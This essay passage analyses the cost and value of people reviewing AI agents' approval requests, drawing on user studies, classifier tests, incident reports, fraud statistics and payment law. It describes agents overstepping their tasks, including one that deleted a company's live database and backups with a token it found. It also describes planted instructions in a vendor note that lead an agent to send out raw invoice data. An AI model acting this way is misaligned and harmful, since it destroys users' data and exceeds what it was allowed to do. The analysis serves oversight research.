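The figure of 1 in 800 assumes ten seconds of reading per request, although many testers may have clicked without reading. Suppose a fifth of them read the command for ten seconds and made all the catches, while the rest clicked almost immediately. The readers' catch rate would be 13.6% ÷ 0.2, or 68%, and careful reading would be worth the time if at least about 1 action in 4,000 were harmful. Someone deciding whether to read requests carefully needs to know how long a careful review takes and how much it catches. Anthropic's announcement gives no response times, so there is no way to separate the testers who read from those who clicked at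 once.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly and accurately 80 unpaid volunteers judged actions an agent proposed. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the actions were unsafe. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, so a short request gives the user no reason to refuse.

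Each volunteer used one of four displays. The break-even rates in the last column assume $60 an hour, a $1,000 loss and no cost for needless refusals.

| Display | Median time | Unsafe actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 45% | 8% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 57% | 10% | 1 in 1,500 |
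| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 68% | 13% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 76% | 14% | 1 in 1,400 |

The short description has the lowest break-even rate because it takes the least time, but the statement of effects is worth the extra time if more than about 1 action in 1,100 is harmful. It takes 17 seconds longer than the short description, worth 28 cents, and stops another 31% of unsafe actions. Its advantage over the full log is less certain. After adjustment, the statement of effects reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

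Needless refusals can matter more than reading time. If each one wastes ten minutes, worth $10, the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 400 for both the short description and the statement of effects. A refusal may waste much less if the agent quickly finds another way to do the task. Still, the calculations above favor human review by setting w to zero.

The second experiment is the simulated day with 113 participants that Salerno and colleagues cite, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without a software background supervised 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved every action individually took an average of 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per request. They blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the required ones. Under the same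 assumptions as before, a review this fast and accurate is worthwhile if at least about 1 action in 4,500 is harmful.

Going beyond the task isn't always harmful, though. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many travelers would welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Excluding the airport call raises the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked to 68%.

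Both experiments probably overstate the share of bad requests that careful users catch in practice. Unsafe or overreaching actions made up half of the requests in one and 39% in the other, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The sessions were also too short to cause much fatigue. A catch rate of 60% among people who see a bad request every minute may not apply to someone who sees one a month.

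If a careful user could keep up that rate, human review would still be useful after a classifier. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in its March test. A user who caught 60% of those misses would stop another 10% of harmful actions. If each harmful action caused a $1,000 loss, a ten-second review would be worth its cost when about 1 in 600 actions was harmful, compared with 1 in 34 for the testers. This assumes that the classifier's misses are no harder for a person to catch than other harmful actions, which nobody has tested. The disagreement over keeping human review after the classifier is therefore largely about whether the person will read the requests.

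Users may be poor judges of how carefully they review requests. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe times when they had overseen an AI system less closely, but they didn't always recognise a lapse as it happened. A follow-up study recorded the gaze and physiological signals of 36 people as they worked with a coding agent. Such recordings could help separate careful reviews from quick clicks.

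Making reviews faster can be worthwhile even if they catch no more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The break-even rate falls when c falls and e stays the same, but unjustified confidence could also lead people to check less later.

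### How often agents' actions are harmful

No company that runs these agents appears to have published the share of actions that are harmful. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents requested, and 0.8% appeared irreversible (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Most of these may have been what the user wanted, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. Some reversible actions also do damage before anyone undoes them, so 0.8% is neither an estimate of the harmful share nor an upper limit on it.

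A designer could gain a lot by asking users to approve only irreversible actions. Suppose software could identify these actions reliably, users caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, and each harmful action caused a $1,000 loss. Reviewing the irreversible actions would pay if 1 in 800 of them was harmful, which is 1 in 100,000 of all the agent's actions. Users would read less than 1% as many requests as they would if they reviewed everything.

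Anthropic's March test suggests a loose upper limit on how often actions are harmful, at least among its own employees. The classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 real actions, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false positives. Even if all those blocks had been correct and the classifier had also missed 17% of harmful actions, only about 1 action in 200 would have been harmful. This limit doesn't hold if Anthropic had removed known harmful actions from the sample. The company also says its set of real overeager actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous before anyone can record it.

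If fewer than 1 in 200 actions are harmful, checking every action after a classifier to prevent $1,000 losses isn't worth the cost for people who review like the testers. At least 1 in 34 actions would have to be harmful, or 1 in 74 at best. The evidence doesn't settle whether their reviews are worth the cost without a classifier, which takes a rate of at least 1 in 800, or after a classifier when the loss is $100,000, which takes at least 1 in 3,400. The true rate could be above or below either threshold.

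*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the harness (the program around the model) approved actions automatically, and 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information. These counts can't be used to calculate how often a review would have been useful, because incident reports leave out the agents' harmless actions.

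People also don't seem to concentrate their reviewing where mistakes are most likely. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 87% of those for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Long tasks have more steps to approve, which makes it harder to review each one. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, the autonomy given to agents varied much more between developers than between each developer's activities. Someone following the rule would check some tasks more than others, because p and H vary from task to task.

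### What a request costs

There is little direct evidence on how long people take to answer approval requests in their own work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The agent made an average of 10.8 tool calls per user instruction. Spending ten seconds reading each call would take 108 seconds, worth $1.80 at $60 an hour, while running the model cost an average of $1.01 at list prices. The $1.80 figure overstates the burden, because many calls only read files and don't normally need approval.

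The Codex logs also record the delay around each tool call, which includes any wait for approval but not the time the tool took to run. The median delay was 0.13 seconds, and only about 1 call in 100 had a delay of more than ten seconds. These developers therefore hardly ever gave a tool call the ten-second review assumed here. Most of their calls probably ran without an approval request.

Answering a request also interrupts whatever the user is doing. Pu, Cai and colleagues studied what people do while an agent works in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Without the researchers' own tool, the 16 participants had a median wait of 76 seconds, left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits, and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs. The study didn't measure how long people took to get back into interrupted work. If each request also takes away a minute of concentration, c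 rises from 17 cents to $1.17, and the testers' break-even rate rises from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 120.

But some users would be watching the agent anyway. Of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed about their daily work, 10 said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though it often felt like wasted time. For these users, reading a request takes no time away from other work, so a review can be worthwhile even when harm is very rare.

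Cutting the number of requests may save less time than expected. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and the participants answered the other 10 requests. They took an average of 120 seconds, only 16% less than people who answered all 18. The model approved only harmless actions, so the remaining requests may have needed more thought. The participants blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that saw every request.

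Reviews can also delay the agent's work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 sessions with a coding agent over 24 hours. In the median session, the model or its tools were running only 20% of the time, and most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes. The pauses included waits for approval, new instructions, and another agent's results, but the study doesn't separate them.

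Long pauses also increase the computing bill. The provider keeps the processed conversation in temporary storage so that the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. In that system, stored conversations expired after five minutes, and reprocessing them accounted for 31.5% of the estimated cost of all sessions. Zhu and colleagues found that the median Claude step reused about 126,000 tokens (pieces of text) of stored conversation. At the prices both studies use for Claude Opus 4.6, reprocessing and storing those tokens costs about 73 cents more than reusing them. If the user takes six minutes to answer a request, the extra computing therefore costs more than four times as much as ten seconds of reading time.

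Automatic checks cause much shorter delays. Wu and colleagues' approval system, Caper, tests commands in a disposable copy of the project. Copying and tracking files takes about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Judging the changes takes additional time, but a model does this instead of the user.

Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests. If removing the interruptions caused this, they were reducing output by far more than the reading time alone. But people chose whether to use auto mode, so something else may explain the difference. Experienced users may submit more code in any mode, and Anthropic's usage data shows that they also rely less on manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, compared with more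 than 40% among people with 750. A company could measure the effect by assigning the mode at random and comparing how much code it keeps from each group.

### More reliable agents, parallel agents and planted instructions

Reviews become less valuable as agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose 1 action in 500 is harmful and would do $1,000 of damage. At the testers' average catch rate, each review saves 27 cents on average and costs 17 cents, so it pays. If agents become ten times as reliable, and the longer runs of harmless requests lower the catch rate to 5%, each review saves only 1 cent on average.

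Users may respond to better agents by giving them more work. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent is ten times as reliable but takes ten times as many actions, the user faces as many harmful actions as before but takes ten times as long to find them by reading requests. That favors checks that don't use a person's time, even if the harm is just as serious.

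Running several agents at once increases the reading. The averages from Zhu and colleagues imply about 150 tool calls per hour of an agent's working time. If every call needed a ten-second review, one agent would require 25 minutes of reading for each hour it worked, and three agents would need more than one full-time reviewer. The testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after the first 50 requests, and three agents would produce that many in less than seven minutes. Real agents ask about only some of their calls, so requests arrive more slowly, but the reading still grows with the number of agents. A person with several agents also has less idle time in which to read requests, and while they answer one agent, the others may be waiting.

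Planted instructions are harder to include in the calculation. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent can overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted, or pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Better models should reduce overstepping and misjudgment. The danger from planted instructions also depends on how often attackers reach the agent, so it can be near zero while the agent works on the user's own files and much higher when it opens a stranger's web page.

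In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 240. If that were the true rate and 1 action in 10,000 followed an attempted attack, a successful attack would occur about once in 2.4 million actions. For a potential loss of $100,000, a tester who reviews only the actions the classifier allows breaks even when about 1 in 31,000 of them is harmful. Under these assumptions, it would not be worthwhile to read every request in order to stop planted instructions.

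Review can become worthwhile if the agent asks for approval only after it has read text from an untrusted source. If those moments make up 1% of the agent's actions and include all the attacks, a successful attack occurs about once in 24,000 reviewed actions, which is just often enough to justify the review. But this estimate uses the highest success rate consistent with the test and an assumed number of attacks, so the real frequency could easily be too low. Attackers can also make the last step look routine, as in the invoice example, so that reviewers catch fewer attacks.

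## How large the losses are and who bears them

The losses of $1,000 and $100,000 in the break-even examples were assumptions. Recent statistics on online fraud can replace Herley's 2009 estimates, but there is much less evidence about the damage that agents do.

### Online fraud since 2009

People who lose money online can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), they reported losing $215.8 million to phishing and spoofing in 2025, and $20.877 billion to all types of internet crime.

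Herley divided his total among US adults online. The Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years and Older* (2026) puts the adult population at 269.8 million in July 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) reports that 96% of adults used the internet that year, or about 259 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports average private-sector pay of $36.85 an hour in October 2025, and the table uses that wage to convert dollars to time.

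| Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | Total | Per online adult | Equivalent time per year | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $0.83 | 1.4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| The above, plus personal data breaches, identity theft, and card and check fraud | $2.0 billion | $7.72 | 13 minutes | 2 seconds |
| The above, plus business email compromise | $5.0 billion | $19.48 | 32 minutes | 5 seconds |
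| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $80.61 | 2.2 hours | 22 seconds |

The top row is close to Herley's result of 33 cents per adult, which was also worth about 1.4 minutes at the wage he used, $14.50 an hour. Cleaning up also takes time, but even ten hours for each of the 191,561 people who complained about phishing would add less than half a minute per adult.

The choice of crime category affects the times in the table much more than the choice of wage. Using $14.50 an hour would make every time about 2.5 times as long, while the time in the bottom row is almost a hundred times the one in the top row. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a victim whose stolen password led to an empty bank account may be counted under identity theft instead of phishing. The FBI describes about 4,700 complaints of account takeover with losses of $359.7 million, many involving criminals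 who posed as a bank's support staff. Those losses exceed the total for phishing, so at least some of them must be counted under other crime types.

A wider category also includes losses that careful reading can't prevent. Some personal data breaches happen on a company's own systems, whatever its customers do. Investment fraud makes up 41% of all reported losses, and reading the address of a fake trading site won't protect a victim who has come to trust it over several weeks. The bottom row is therefore far too high as an upper limit on the losses that advice about web addresses could prevent.

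Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimated that online scams and crimes cost at least $119 billion in 2024, while the FBI recorded $16.6 billion that year. The group's estimate for 2025 is $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total for that year, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission estimated that all consumer fraud cost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

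Corrections for unreported losses are very uncertain. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission estimates that they lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or about 4 to 34 times as much (ConsumerAffairs, *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*). Nobody knows which multiple applies to phishing, although people probably report small losses less often than large ones.

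If actual phishing losses are seven times the reported amount, they equal the value of just under 10 minutes of each adult's time a year. If they are 34 times the reported amount, they equal 46 minutes. Reading web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so Herley's conclusion that elaborate checks aren't worth the time holds even at the higher figure. A two-second daily glance takes 12 minutes a year, which is more than the losses are worth at seven times the reported amount. At 34 times, the glance is worthwhile if it prevents about a quarter of the losses.

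### When an average misleads

The figure of 83 cents for phishing is an average that includes people who lost nothing. The average complaint involves about $1,100 for phishing and about $118,500 for investment fraud. Losses per complaint also rise with age, from about $2,100 among people under 20 to $38,000 among those aged 60 or over. A Federal Trade Commission official told Congress that the increase in fraud since 2020 comes largely from people who lost $100,000 or more.

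Two risks can have the same average loss even if only one of them could ruin the user. Suppose one type of agent action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing the user $1,000, and another has a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of costing $1 million. The expected loss is 10 cents in both cases. But most people could recover from losing $1,000, while losing $1 million would close many small businesses. The owners of those businesses may reasonably pay more than 10 cents to avoid that risk.

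How much more depends on how much they have. A common model in economics treats equal percentage changes in wealth as equally important, so losing half of $1 million is as bad as losing half of $1,000. Under this model, the most that someone with wealth W should pay to remove a small chance p of losing L is approximately

p × W × ln(W ÷ (W − L)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Wealth | Worth paying to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1,000 | Worth paying to avoid a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of losing $1 million |
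| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.01 million | 10 cents | 47 cents |
| $1.1 million | 10 cents | 26 cents |
| $1 billion | 10 cents | 10 cents |

The size of each loss can change whether a review is worthwhile, even when the expected annual loss is the same. Suppose a business worth $1.1 million has an agent that asks for approval 100 times a day, 250 days a year. Reading each request for ten seconds at $60 an hour costs about $4,200 a year. If harmful actions cause losses of $1,000 each, two or three times a year, the expected loss is $2,500 a year, and reading costs more than it could save on average. If the risk is instead a single $1 million loss with a 1 in 400 chance each year, the expected loss is still $2,500, but the business could lose nearly everything. Removing that risk is worth about $6,600 a year, so reading is worthwhile if it catches at least 63% of the harmful actions.

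Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. At that rate, a year of reading would be worth about $900 to the business but cost $4,200. In this example, caution about ruin multiplied the value of a review by 2.6, which is enough to reverse a close result but not to make up for inattention. An owner who worries about ruin would usually do better to keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

The same applies to Herley's argument from average harm. Someone with $1,200 in savings who might lose $1,100 to a phishing site is in a similar position to the business. The model raises the value of protection by a factor of 2.7, far too little to close the 164-fold gap Herley found between the time spent reading addresses and the time it could save. Averages therefore work well enough for phishing, even for many people with little money, but they are a worse guide where costs and benefits are close and the loss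 would be ruinous.

Rare losses are also a problem because nobody can estimate their frequency from experience. If an agent has taken a million actions without a $1 million loss, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, which would make the expected loss $3 per action instead of 10 cents. The company therefore couldn't use that record to show that a 17-cent review costs more than it saves.

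### Reports of damage by agents

There appear to be no statistics like the FBI's for mistakes by AI agents. Complaints that the FBI labeled as related to AI accounted for $893 million in losses in 2025, but it applies that label to any complaint that mentions AI, including those about criminals who used it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* has the best collection of cases, with 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were posted as issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

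Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then used an AI agent to label all 290 and checked its work themselves.

The collection leaves out harmless actions and accidents that nobody reported, so it can't show how often agents do damage. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more likely to post on GitHub. People also can't report damage they haven't noticed. In 10% of the cases where the researchers could tell, the user noticed only later, and in 8% the affected user never noticed. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers and mostly involve the theft of passwords or keys.

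The reports are more useful for judging how serious the damage can be. Among cases where the researchers could tell whether the files were recoverable, 31% were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% were permanent, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since people who can quickly restore a file have little reason to report the loss. About 42% of the harmful cases affected system files, personal files or secrets outside the project the agent was working on.

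In 80 of the 105 reports in which user review failed, the action was approved automatically, so those reports don't show whether a reviewer would have stopped it. In 31 reports, including some of the 80, the request was so uninformative that even a careful reader could miss a problem. For example, Codex asked a user to approve a dense one-line script to replace a single word in a file outside the project. It also offered to stop asking about the script's editing command, which can change any file the user can edit. Another request showed only "python3 setup.py", a routine command to install software, which could run any code hidden in setup.py.

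The researchers' remedy, a file system called YoloFS, mainly makes damage reversible. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, shows the agent what each command did, and asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, users had fewer requests to answer and agents succeeded as often as before. This is a small test by the system's designers, and holding back file changes can't protect a database on someone else's server.

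### The PocketOS database

In April 2026, the AI agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single instruction to Railway, the company that hosted them. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and vehicle records of car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers can't operate without the software.

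The agent had found that login details didn't match, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this. The Verge cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did.

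TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. It is less clear whether Cursor had asked someone at PocketOS to approve the command first. If it hadn't, nobody had a request to review, and the case is little evidence of how carefully people review them.

If Cursor did ask for approval, a careful reader had one good reason to refuse, since fixing login details doesn't normally require deleting storage. But the reader probably couldn't have told from the command alone that the volume held live customer data, that the token worked outside the test environment, or that the backups were on the same volume. Someone who thought the agent was deleting a test copy could have read the whole command and still approved it.

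Railway was in a much better position to ask for confirmation. A message such as "This will delete the live database and all its backups" would have been hard to misunderstand. It would also have taken almost none of the customer's time, because companies rarely delete a whole storage volume. If a business does this five times a year and spends a minute on each confirmation, the cost is $5 a year at $60 an hour. To break even, the message would have to prevent one $100,000 loss every 20,000 years. By contrast, reading 100 requests a day costs about $4,200 a year and would have to prevent such a loss about once every 24 years.

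The case also shows how hard it is to estimate H. PocketOS at first seemed to have lost months of data, and it began rebuilding what it could by hand. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, so the final loss was much smaller than it first appeared. PocketOS was lucky, because its own backups had been lost along with the database. The first reports therefore overstated the damage, but an estimate based only on the final loss would understate the risk the company took.

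### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

Bank refunds, which gave the customers in Herley's argument little reason to take care, cover a smaller share of fraud today. Regulation E applies only to transfers the customer didn't authorise, but many victims now send the money themselves after a criminal deceives them. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 had some connection with cryptocurrency, where there is usually no bank to reverse the payment.

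A payment by an AI agent raises a similar problem, because the customer gave the agent permission to act. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, the customer is liable even if that person does more than the customer allowed, such as buying a television with a card lent for groceries.

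This rule was meant for people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, or that the customer gave access to the company that runs it. Either way, a customer whose agent books the wrong flight would probably have no right to a refund from the bank. The customer has a stronger claim if an attacker planted the instructions that caused the payment, since the customer never meant to give the attacker access. The regulation doesn't directly address that case.

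Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used a lost or stolen card or login, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. A bank might argue that giving an AI agent a password was grossly negligent, a risk US customers don't face under Regulation E.

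The directive also requires banks to check the customer's identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments. The check must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. If an agent tries to pay an airline €240, the customer will usually have to confirm both details in the bank's app. The law therefore requires an approval request that shows the most important facts. A customer who confirms it without reading has probably authorised the payment and will find it hard to get a refund. Banks can skip the check for some small or repeated payments, so an agent could make a series of those without an approval request.

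Payment rules don't help someone whose agent deletes files. That person would have to claim against the provider, whose terms usually limit what it will pay. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, and so would bear at least $760 of a $1,000 loss. A small firm that lost $1 million would bear almost all of it. To recover anything, the customer would also have to show that OpenAI was liable. Consumer law in some countries can override such terms.

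### What changes when someone else pays

Agent users therefore often bear more of the loss than bank customers do, so they have more reason to read requests. Suppose 1 action in 500 would cause a $1,000 loss, a ten-second review costs 17 cents, and a careful user catches 60% of harmful actions. The table compares a user who bears the whole loss with one who gets back everything above $50.

| Cost per action | Everyone's total | User's share without refunds | User's share with refunds |
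| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the request | $0.97 | $0.97 | $0.21 |
| Approve without reading | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.10 |

Without refunds, the user saves $1.03 per action by reading. With refunds, the user saves 11 cents per action by not reading, while whoever pays the refunds loses an extra $1.14. The total cost of each choice is the same with or without refunds, but refunds lead the user to make the more expensive choice, which doubles the total.

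This is a reason to leave losses with users only if they are good reviewers. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reading lowers the total from $2.00 to about $1.89, so making users bear the loss would save at most 11 cents per action. A provider that had to pay the refunds would have reason to spend up to $1.90 per action on preventing losses, for example with a better classifier or automatic backups. If that prevents most of the harm for a few cents per action, everyone is better off when the provider pays, even though users stop reading.

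Large companies can also bear rare losses more easily. In the earlier example, a business with $1.1 million would pay up to 26 cents to avoid a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of losing $1 million, but a company with $1 billion would pay only 10 cents. The provider could cover the loss, charge each customer 15 cents per action, and leave both sides better off. To protect itself against careless customers, it could refuse to cover anyone who gives an agent access to live data without a separate backup.
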